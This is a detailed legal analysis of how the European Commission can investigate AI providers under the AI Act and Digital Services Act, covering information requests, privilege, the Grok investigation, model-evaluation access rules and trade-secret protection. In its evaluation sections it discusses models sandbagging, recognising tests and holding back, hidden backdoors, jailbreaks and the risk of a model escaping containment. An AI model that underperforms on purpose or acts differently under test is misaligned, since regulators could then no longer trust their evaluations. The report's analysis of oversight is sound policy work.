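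For an AI company, the line would probably run as follows:

| The Commission could ask | The company could refuse to answer |
|---|---|
| Which monitors were running during the tests? | Why did you fail to monitor the tests adequately? |
| Who saw the warning signs, when, and whom did they tell? | Did you knowingly ignore a systemic risk? |
| What records did you make of the decision to resume testing? | Do you accept that resuming breached Article 55? |

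*Orkem* prevents the Commission from forcing a company to make a new admission. It does not protect a memo that a safety researcher wrote before the investigation, even if the memo states outright that the company is breaking its own rules.

It is less clear whether the Commission can ask about a company's reasons. Asking why managers thought a model was safe enough to release, for example, is a question about purpose as well as fact, and the company could argue that an honest answer would amount to a confession. But providers have a duty to assess systemic risk, so the Commission can fairly ask for the assessment the company made at the time. It would have a weaker case for demanding a new explanation of a decision the company never documented.

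### Advice from lawyers

EU law protects a company's correspondence with its lawyers, but the protection is narrower than American companies are used to. In 2003 officials inspected the British offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, and its subsidiary Akcros. They copied two emails between the subsidiary's general manager and an in-house competition lawyer at Akzo Nobel. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, but the Court of Justice held in 2010 that the emails were not privileged (*Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission*, C-550/07 P). The Court reasoned that an employee depends too much on the company to count as an independent lawyer.

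The Commission could therefore probably obtain a memo from an AI company's general counsel warning the board that a release might breach the Act. Copying an in-house lawyer into a discussion among engineers would not protect it either.

Investigators may also be able to demand advice from outside lawyers in the United States. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (155/79), the Court limited legal privilege to communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. OpenAI or Anthropic could object that this rule makes little sense for a company in San Francisco, which naturally consults lawyers there, and a court might be sympathetic. Until a court accepts that argument, a careful company would get its most sensitive advice on the AI Act from an outside lawyer qualified in the EU.

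### Powers beyond asking questions

In competition cases, the Commission can search a company's offices rather than rely on what the company sends. The Digital Services Act gives it similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines, but it has no such powers over model providers.

| Tool | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | By letter or binding decision | By letter or binding decision |
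| Interviews | With the person's consent | With the person's consent |
| Inspections | Business premises, and homes with a judge's permission | Business premises |
| Explanations during an inspection | Staff explain facts and documents | The company must also explain its algorithms and IT systems |
| Orders to keep documents | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 10% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

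The Digital Services Act is better suited to software because it lets officials require a company to explain how its algorithms work, during an inspection or as part of routine monitoring. Cartel investigators usually look for evidence of contacts between companies, such as an email about prices. Someone investigating a platform needs to know why its algorithm promotes one post over another, which may not be recorded in any document.

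An order to keep documents may be as important as an inspection, because companies routinely delete old messages and change their software. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, listed such orders, information requests and dialogues with companies among the tools the Commission had already used.

The Commission can also build a case on a company's risk reports and its answers to questions. On 3 December 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), it listed evidence including Meta's replies to information requests, public evidence and complaints forwarded by national authorities, but no inspection. It also compared four years of Meta's risk assessments and concluded that the company had not learned from experience.

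That case is encouraging for the AI Office, which will have a series of Model Reports to compare in the same way. But the Commission took more than two and a half years from opening proceedings in April 2024 to reach even a preliminary finding, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

### The investigation of X and Grok

The Commission's investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, is the fullest example of these powers applied to AI. X includes Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. The investigation began in December 2023, before Grok was an issue, and at first concerned illegal content, advertising and design features such as X's blue checkmarks.

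In January 2025 the Commission issued demands to X about its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which posts each user sees. It ordered X to supply detailed documentation by 15 February and, separately, to preserve internal documents about planned changes to the algorithm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*). It also demanded access to some of X's technical interfaces (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*).

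Officials can use access to the interfaces to compare how posts actually spread with the company's account of the algorithm in its documents. The preservation order covered changes that X had not yet made, so the company could not replace the algorithm without keeping records of the old one. AI models change just as often, and an investigator may need to know what a model was like several versions ago.

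Grok became a subject of the investigation after users got it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order extended one from 2025 and came before the Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok.

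That investigation followed on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission also extended its older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system. The Commission said it might send more questions, hold interviews or carry out inspections.

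X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After studying the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service. Companies that write their own risk reports can leave out whatever they consider out of scope, and an AI company could likewise leave an internal model out of a Model Report.

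Internal records can also reveal facts that a company is unlikely to volunteer. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Investigators could check this by requesting staffing records, and internal messages might show whether anyone had asked for more staff.

By early December 2026 the Grok investigation was still open, and the Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings. The order to keep documents expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it. The investigation has taken more than ten months, even though the harm was visible on a public website and the Commission has wider powers in this case than it has over model providers.

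The part of the case that began in 2023 has gone further. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. It found, among other things, that X's blue checkmarks deceived users. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting infringements behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

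X is nevertheless asking the General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). American AI companies could hope for similar support if they challenged the Commission. The US government's view would not change the legal test, but the Commission has to expect well-funded opponents and should draft its requests accordingly.

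### Which internal records a request under the AI Act could reach

The Commission would do best to tie each request to a particular model, duty and period. Take the Hugging Face incident. It could ask OpenAI for records from late May to 21 July 2026 about the warning signs, the outage and the decision to resume testing. It would explain that it was examining whether the company had managed the systemic risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved. The case law suggests that such a request could reach most kinds of internal record:

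| Record | Could the Commission get it? | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing logs | Very probably, for a specified model and period | The logs concern a model the Act does not cover |
| Safety-team memos | Very probably, even if they are damaging | The memo repeats privileged advice from an outside lawyer |
| Board papers | Probably, where they deal with risk or a release | The rest of the paper is about other business |
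| Emails and chat messages | Probably, for named people and specific search terms | The search is too broad or too intrusive |

Confidentiality would not usually be a good reason to refuse, because the Commission has to protect what it receives.

The Commission has the better argument on whether Article 91 covers emails, because Regulation 1/2003 also uses the word "information", and the General Court let the Commission demand Meta's internal documents under that wording. A company could still argue that "information" means only answers to questions, which would exclude emails.

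It is more troublesome that Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect an infringement. This makes routine supervision easier, since the Commission can ask a company how it protects its weights without accusing it of anything. But the judges in the competition cases assessed whether a request was necessary by reference to a suspected infringement. Without one, they would have less basis for deciding whether a keyword search was necessary, and might be reluctant to let the Commission read managers' messages just to see whether anything was wrong. The Commission would be prudent to state a suspicion before it asks for emails.

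Corporate structure could also make records harder to obtain. Competition law applies to an "undertaking", which can include a whole corporate group, while the AI Act places its duties on the "provider". OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, as the legal provider, might claim that it has no control over the emails of researchers who work for its American parent. The Commission could answer that a provider must be able to account for how the model was developed, whoever employs the developers. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company shield its records by choosing which subsidiary acts as the provider, but no court has yet had to decide this.

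## How deep the Commission can look into a model: the 2026 rules on evaluations

The Commission can order an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act to check what a company has written about its model against the model itself. That article allows access through an application programming interface (API) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", wording that leaves much open to dispute. The Commission filled in the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026. Article 2 of the regulation covers access to the model, and Articles 3 and 4 cover the outside experts who may test it.

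### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission demands access by a formal decision, which must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without these standards, a company could technically comply while letting evaluators run only a few tests at a time. If evaluators wanted 50 attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt took two hours, the tests would take more than a year one at a time but about two days with 200 running at once.

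Article 2 lists six kinds of access but does not define them:

| Access to | What an evaluator can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An API | Send the model questions and tasks, and read its outputs | What the model does when someone asks in a way the evaluator thought of |
| Internal versions and tools (probably the meaning of "internal access") | Use what customers never get, such as snapshots from training | Abilities that later safety training has hidden |
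| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs, tests or filters the model | Flawed tests, or safeguards that do less than the company says |
| Weights | Study the model's internal computations and retrain it | Abilities that appear only after someone modifies the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the machines and cloud services that run the model | Weak isolation, or too many accounts that can reach the weights |
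| The system's state | Inspect and change it while the model is working | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

An engineer can read the source code of a content filter and see what it blocks, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so evaluators have to run the model and measure what happens. They can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each word. They can also calculate gradients, which show how the result would change if any of those numbers changed slightly.

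"System state" could mean the activations or, for an agent, its files and its memory of the task so far. Researchers change activations to find out how they affect a model's behaviour. For example, if evaluators can identify the pattern that appears when a model recognises a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the power to "modify" could let officials alter a live model. Experimenting on a separate copy would avoid that, but Article 2 does not require one.

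BSA also pointed out that many models run on another company's cloud, where the provider may have no right to give officials access. The final text does not address this. The problem matters less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the Commission can run its own copy.

### Why queries alone can miss a dangerous ability

With ordinary API access, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. This is the safest arrangement for the company, and it can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model can't.

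Part of the difficulty is that random testing can miss rare failures. If one prompt in 10,000 brings out a dangerous answer, an evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, is even harder to find by chance. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which black-box methods proved unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

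Those safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator may not know whether it could have written one. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps the evaluator distinguish refusal from inability, and so does testing a version trained without refusals. A company can offer both through an API, so some weaknesses of black-box testing come from what companies choose to provide.

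Other improvements require access to the model's internals. If evaluators can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, they can measure abilities too rare to show up in a sample. They feed the model a correct answer word by word, in a single pass, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to those words. A result of 0.001 means the model would produce that answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

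Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples, to bring out abilities that safety training suppressed. With access to activations and gradients, they can attack the model through its internal computations. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such attacks uncovered dangerous abilities that queries had missed. Their paper reviews other researchers' work and does not estimate how often black-box tests of the most advanced models fail. It therefore gives good reason to make deeper access available, but not to require it for every evaluation.

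Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, cites an example to support access to weights and infrastructure. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it reported that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". But by Uuk's own account, METR would have needed the model's internal reasoning, which a company can show through an API, so the example better supports fuller API access.

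### As much access as an employee, or more

Under Article 2, access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and may go beyond them. This is mainly because an evaluator who can do less than the company's own testers can hardly contradict them. If the company measured hacking ability on a version without refusals and the Commission could test only the version customers use, a lower score from the Commission would prove nothing. Uuk adds that listing the kinds of access in law should prevent long legal battles over what the Commission may request.

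The Commission's draft of March 2026 would have given it only the access that a company's own employees have. According to PPC Land (2026), AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this was "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The final text removes the inconsistency by letting the Commission go beyond employees' access, so a company can't refuse to let it inspect activations because none of the company's staff can. But it also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which comes close to the limit the association wanted.

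The security objection is that every additional person with access to the weights is another target for spies and hackers. Under the Code of Practice, companies are supposed to keep that number small. BSA argued that compulsory access to weights contradicts the strict protection regulators otherwise expect, and would encourage governments with weaker security or hostile aims to demand access too. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted the Commission to prefer API access and use anything deeper only as a last resort.

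This is a strong argument against giving evaluators a copy of the weights to take away, but a much weaker one against letting them work with the weights on the company's own servers. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that allow many of the deeper tests without the weights leaving those servers, and evaluators can also work on site. Some risk remains, since a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Under Article 2, the Commission can choose such arrangements by setting conditions in its decision, but it is not obliged to.

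BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code from the list as well. That would have achieved little, because the Act itself names source code and an implementing regulation cannot override the Act.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports the rule because a company that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. For example, if a company learned from its logs that officials were testing attacks on water-treatment software, it could train the model to refuse those tasks before the next round. The model would then score better but be no less likely to help with attacks on power stations.

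But logs also help a company notice that someone is stealing its weights. CCIA Europe argued that disabling them conflicts with the duty to protect the model under Article 55 and could break rules enforced by data protection, cybersecurity or financial authorities. BSA added that a provider without logs cannot check whether officials used their access only for the evaluation, and it saw no basis for the rule in Article 92. That legal objection is more persuasive against disabling logs than against access to weights, which fits more easily among "further appropriate technical means". The Commission would probably answer that access is of little use if the company can watch every test.

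The rule could also cause problems for the Commission. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that without an audit trail, the Commission may find it harder to prove what the evaluators did and so to justify measures against the provider. The Commission can keep its own records, but a company facing a recall would want other records to check them against.

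OpenAI's monitors were off during the tests that led to the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, and an order to disable all logging during a cyber evaluation would recreate that weakness. A better order would hide the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers from the company but keep the alarms on for large data transfers and unexpected internet traffic. The words "to the extent necessary" allow this, and BSA and CCIA Europe both proposed similar compromises, such as a jointly agreed logging protocol.

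### Choosing the outside experts

The Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff, but its AI safety unit is small, so it will probably want help. Article 4 gives it three ways to find experts:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and use the responses to build a standing list, from which it can later pick people without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.
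- It can use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel because one of the panel's main tasks is to warn the Commission about risky models. The AI Act allows such appointments, so the objection has little legal force, but a conflict of interest is possible. A panel member who led the work on an alert about a model could then be appointed to test whether the alert was right. Articles 3 and 4 do not rule this out, but the Commission would be wise to choose someone else.

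When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout. The Commission must also assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

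None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, and 12 months is a short period by EU standards. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the previous five years. But because few people can do this work and experience at a developer is useful, Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028, and only then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous year. Uuk also proposed that experts wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a provider. Article 3 has no such waiting period, so an expert could assess a company's model and take a job there within months.

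Even the 12-month rule may create difficulties, because developers hire outside evaluators themselves. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring those evaluators' qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission appoints, but both groups will come from the same small field. A contract to test a model for OpenAI in March would count against an organisation that the Commission wanted to appoint in November.

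A provider that thinks an appointed expert lacks the required qualities can submit "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert lacks them. This standard is hard to meet, since a company may suspect that an expert has been advising a rival but be unable to prove it. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt because their circumstances have changed, or who fails to keep information secure. Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

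### How the draft changed

The Commission took comments on its draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* records that the draft required access to be "timely and effective". The final version made this requirement considerably more specific.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
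|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | No express limit in Article 2 | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employees' access | May include all levels | May include all levels and more |
| Quality of access | Timely and effective | By a deadline, without constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
| Logging | Disable and remove | Disable |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Declaration required |
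| Provider's objection to an expert | No procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

Companies gained more procedural protection, though not all they wanted. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission chose a period halfway between that and the one in its draft. The Commission gave up very little on the powers themselves. BSA had asked it to remove source code, weights, the power to modify, employee-level access and the rule on logging, and all five are in the final text. BSA also wanted a structured dialogue with the provider before every demand for access, but that dialogue remains optional.

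The 2026 rules include the declaration of interests and the procedure for dismissing experts that Uuk requested. They do not include the requested rule tying the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, or the duty to publish a summary of the results. Uuk also requested an explicit right to test versions without safeguards. Article 2 does not mention such versions, but the Commission can argue that a model trained to refuse is subject to a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. If the company's own testers use a version without safeguards, the Commission can also rely on employee-level access.

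### A hypothetical evaluation for cyber risk

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU and has reported that the model cannot attack well-defended industrial systems without expert help. In January, security researchers publish evidence that it can. The Commission consults the AI Board and decides to evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluation on this ground does not require the Commission to request documents first.

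The Commission orders the company to provide access within three weeks. It asks for the version customers use, a version without refusals or filters, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to fine-tune the model and inspect its activations. The work will take place on an isolated cluster at the company to protect the weights. The company must not record the prompts or answers, but its security alarms stay on. The company can challenge the decision in court, though it would normally have to comply in the meantime or risk a fine.

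The Commission appoints a panel member who specialises in cybersecurity and a testing firm from its standing list. The company objects that the firm worked for a competitor eight months earlier. The firm had declared the contract, which was for an unrelated language test, and the Commission keeps the firm on.

The evaluators build 40 simulated industrial networks, none connected to the internet, and let the model attack each one many times. They count a network as breached if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

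| Version of the model | Networks breached, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| As sold to customers | 4 |
| Without refusals and filters | 11 |
| Without refusals and filters, after fine-tuning on public examples of attacks | 23 |

A test of the customer version alone would have found 4 breaches and missed most of the danger. The rise to 11 shows how much the company depends on its safeguards, which a jailbreak might defeat. The rise to 23 is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught the model new skills as well as drawing out existing ones. To check, the evaluators fine-tune a weaker model on the same examples. That model breaches only 2 networks, so the examples alone do not explain the result. The evaluators then look for signs in the activations that the original model recognised the simulations as tests and held back, but find nothing conclusive.

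The evaluators report to the Commission, which compares their findings with the company's Model Report. If the findings raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk, such as stronger filters or an end to fine-tuning by customers. It might also accept a binding commitment from the company. If the company shows that the simulated networks were much easier to attack than real ones, the Commission might order more tests or take no action.

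Articles 2 to 4 set no deadline for finishing this work. They also include no rules for containing a model during the Commission's own tests and do not establish who would be responsible if it escaped. After the incidents of 2026, the Commission should address containment and responsibility in its decision.

### A view of the model, not of the people

An official who is given an employee's access to a model does not also get access to the rest of the company. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 2 of the implementing regulation elaborates on that power. An engineer's account may also give access to the team's chat channels and meeting notes, but those are not part of the model. The Commission recognises the difference in its *Call for participants* of November 2026, which describes embedded evaluation as a separate method that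 gives outsiders access to a provider's staff and documents as well as its models.

In the hypothetical case, the evaluators could establish that the company had understated the model's abilities. They could not interview the engineer who ran the original test or find out whether a manager had seen a worse result and left it out. With access to the infrastructure, they might see which accounts opened a file of test results and when, but not what the account holders decided after reading it.

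### Whether the Commission has ordered an evaluation

The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked by a journalist on 11 September about the incidents at OpenAI, said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them. In December a spokesperson said of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". That appears to rule out an evaluation of either company up to then, but the Commission could have begun one at another company, because it does not have to announce evaluations.

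ENISA's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 do not count, because the agency got the model through negotiation and not under a Commission decision.

The AI Office has been preparing, however. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser, a role that includes work on model testing. The Office has also sought outside technical help to evaluate the safety and security of AI agents.

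## How trade secrets and security-sensitive information are protected

A company cannot withhold a document from the Commission on the grounds that it contains trade secrets, but confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can do with the document afterwards. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) calls confidentiality under the Act "reactive" because it restricts what authorities pass on without removing the company's duty to disclose.

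Article 78, the Act's main confidentiality provision, places duties on whoever receives the information, including the Commission, and gives companies no right to withhold any. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly about companies' business relations and costs, even after they leave their jobs. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires outside experts who evaluate models to comply with Article 339 too.

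The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 mainly protects companies against rivals and disloyal employees. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. As Margoni and King point out, Articles 1(2)(b) and 3(2) of the directive allow disclosure that EU law requires. A company therefore cannot use the directive to resist a valid request under Article 91 of the AI Act.

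In 2025 the Court of Justice took a similar approach to a dispute between private parties, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and the credit agency cited trade secrets when the customer asked how the check worked. The Court held that the agency had to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two parties' interests. Margoni and King argue that the same reasoning should apply to AI companies. The analogy is imperfect because the authority in that case would decide between two private parties, whereas the Commission both demands the information and rules on the company's claim that it is secret.

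A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can obstruct regulators just by asserting confidentiality, while regulators can disclose only what is "strictly necessary". This misreads Article 78, which applies those words to the data that authorities request. The critique is more persuasive about tactics, because a company that marks every page as secret can cause long disputes about what the Commission may show to others, even though it can't keep the pages from the Commission. Margoni and King cite a survey of decisions from 2023 in which national judges routinely rejected claims that "all company information" was a trade secret.

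### What Article 78 requires of the Commission

*Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. Companies can therefore argue that a request asks for more than is necessary. Article 91 doesn't give them this argument, since it lets the Commission demand a provider's standard documentation without showing why the documentation is needed. The argument would probably fail for documents that the Act already requires companies to keep for the Commission. It would be much stronger against a demand for a copy of a model's weights if the Commission could run the same tests on the company's own servers.

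Authorities must also take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, which the article does not specify, and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The time limit for imposing a fine can stretch to ten years, so the Commission could justify keeping a safety memo well into the 2030s. It would struggle to justify keeping a model's weights that long, because the test results are the main evidence once testing is over.

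Article 78 has several exceptions:

- Its protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.
- The Commission and member states can still exchange information and issue warnings.
- Companies and others must still provide information that national criminal law requires.
- The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

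The exception for warnings is the most useful in an emergency. If a confidential test report showed that a model could shut down a common type of hospital equipment, the Commission could warn hospitals without publishing the method. The exception for foreign regulators may not cover the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory powers, even though it has more experience of testing advanced models than most public bodies.

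The article protects commercial interests, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* also lists public and national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings as interests to protect. The Commission may therefore have to keep a list of unrepaired software flaws secret even if the company that supplied the list is willing to publish it.

### How a rival's document moves through a case file

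The 2026 regulation has more detailed rules for proceedings that could lead to a fine. These rules matter most when the Commission has obtained a document from someone other than the accused company. For example, the Commission might open proceedings against one developer over a failed sandbox, ask a rival how it isolates its own models, and receive a 30-page description.

When a rival has given the Commission a document, Article 9 requires the Commission to tell the rival that the accused developer may get access to it. The Commission can then set a deadline for the rival to identify the secrets, justify each claim, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe what each redaction covers. The rival must justify its claims part by part even if it marked the whole document as secret. If it ignores the deadline, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential.

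The accused developer can ask for the file once it receives the Commission's preliminary findings. Under Article 8, it gets every document cited in the findings, with the secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the entire file without redactions. The developer must name them to the Commission in advance, and they may not tell their client what they read. The Commission can make them read the most sensitive documents at its own premises. Meta's lawyers and Commission officials used a comparable arrangement, a virtual data room, to sort personal documents in a competition case.

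The advisers cannot be the developer's employees when the Commission sets these terms. If they join the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it, they must report this and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. They may still take the job, and those who join a competitor may remember how the developer they investigated built its sandbox.

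In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document even from these advisers, if the likely harm to the rival from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence. A page describing an unrepaired weakness in the rival's sandbox might qualify. Withholding evidence can weaken the Commission's case, because EU courts generally do not let it rely on evidence that the accused company had no chance to answer.

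If the advisers decide that their client needs to know something in the document, they have one week from receiving access to request a non-confidential version for the client or access for additional outside advisers. The Commission first asks the rival to agree, and if the rival refuses, the Commission decides.

The Commission may also conclude that a passage is not secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. It must then inform the rival, which has one week to object. If the rival objects, the Commission can disclose the passage only after adopting a decision with reasons and waiting at least another week, during which the rival can seek an urgent court order. This safeguard goes back to *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (53/85), in which the Court of Justice held in 1986 that a company must have a chance to go to court before the Commission gives its business secrets to a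 complainant. The accused developer can use the information it obtains only in the same proceedings or in related cases under the AI Act, so it could not use it to sue the rival for patent infringement.

Companies can also mark secrets in the Commission's final decision before publication. Professional secrecy can protect the reputations as well as the know-how of companies that a decision mentions but does not penalise. In *Pergan v Commission* (T-474/04), the General Court ruled in 2007 that the Commission could not publish passages implicating a chemicals company in a cartel when the operative part of its decision had not held the company liable.

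These procedures have no independent arbiter. In competition cases, a hearing officer separate from the investigators settles disputes about confidentiality. BSA, the software trade association, asked for an independent arbiter under the AI Act too, along with a right to an oral hearing. The final regulation provides for neither, so the Commission decides whether to release a rival's secrets in a case it is pursuing.

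Article 9 also covers only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened, and it had opened none by early December 2026. The answers to its August information requests therefore had only the general protection of Article 78 and Article 339, without the item-by-item procedure. If the Commission later adds those answers to a case file, following the same steps would be sensible, because Article 8 gives outside advisers access to everything in the file.

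### Whether journalists and competitors could get it

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, lets any EU citizen, resident or company request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from businesses. Applicants do not have to give a reason, so a competitor has the same rights as a journalist. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply.

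The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards would probably be covered by the public security exception. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

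The courts have made it hard to obtain the Commission's investigation files. The German energy company EnBW believed a cartel had overcharged it for electrical equipment and requested the Commission's file to support a claim for damages. In *Commission v EnBW* (C-365/12 P), the Court of Justice held in 2014 that the Commission could presume, without examining each document, that releasing such a file would harm commercial interests and its investigations. One reason was that competition law has its own, stricter rules on who can see the file.

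Drug companies have had less success. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (C-175/18 P), the company tried to stop the EU's medicines agency from releasing a partly redacted clinical study report. The Court ruled against it in 2020 because there was no general presumption of secrecy for such reports and the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

No court appears to have decided which approach applies to documents under the AI Act. The file of a fine proceeding closely resembles the one in *EnBW*, because Articles 8 and 9 restrict access to it similarly. A Model Report that a company submits routinely, outside any proceedings, looks more like PTC's study report, so the Commission might have to review it page by page and release the harmless parts. A careful company would therefore identify its secrets and justify keeping them confidential when it submits the report, although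 the Code of Practice does not call for this.

One case suggests that public curiosity about an AI system is not enough to get much information about it released. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, requested documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an automated lie detector for border checks. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the EU research agency's refusal but let the agency withhold commercially sensitive information. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

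The Commission's own documents are easier to obtain than those it receives from companies. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. They showed that the Commission's trade department had pressed for changes to the draft AI Act, and that officials' and auditors' access to source code was restricted because of a digital trade agreement. A journalist might use a similar request to learn how the AI Office chose whom to question, even if the companies' answers stayed secret.

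### Why model weights are different

The rules on trade secrets rest on the assumption that a leak mostly hurts the owner, who can seek compensation. Many of these secrets also lose value quickly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only an eighth of the computation after two years, so a training method worth hiding today may soon be out of date.

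The theft of a model's weights can harm people who never dealt with the company. A thief can copy the weights, remove the safeguards through further training and run the model where no one can monitor it, and no court order can recover every copy. The harm depends on what the model can do, so the weights of a model that can be used to attack hospitals would need protection even if they had no commercial value.

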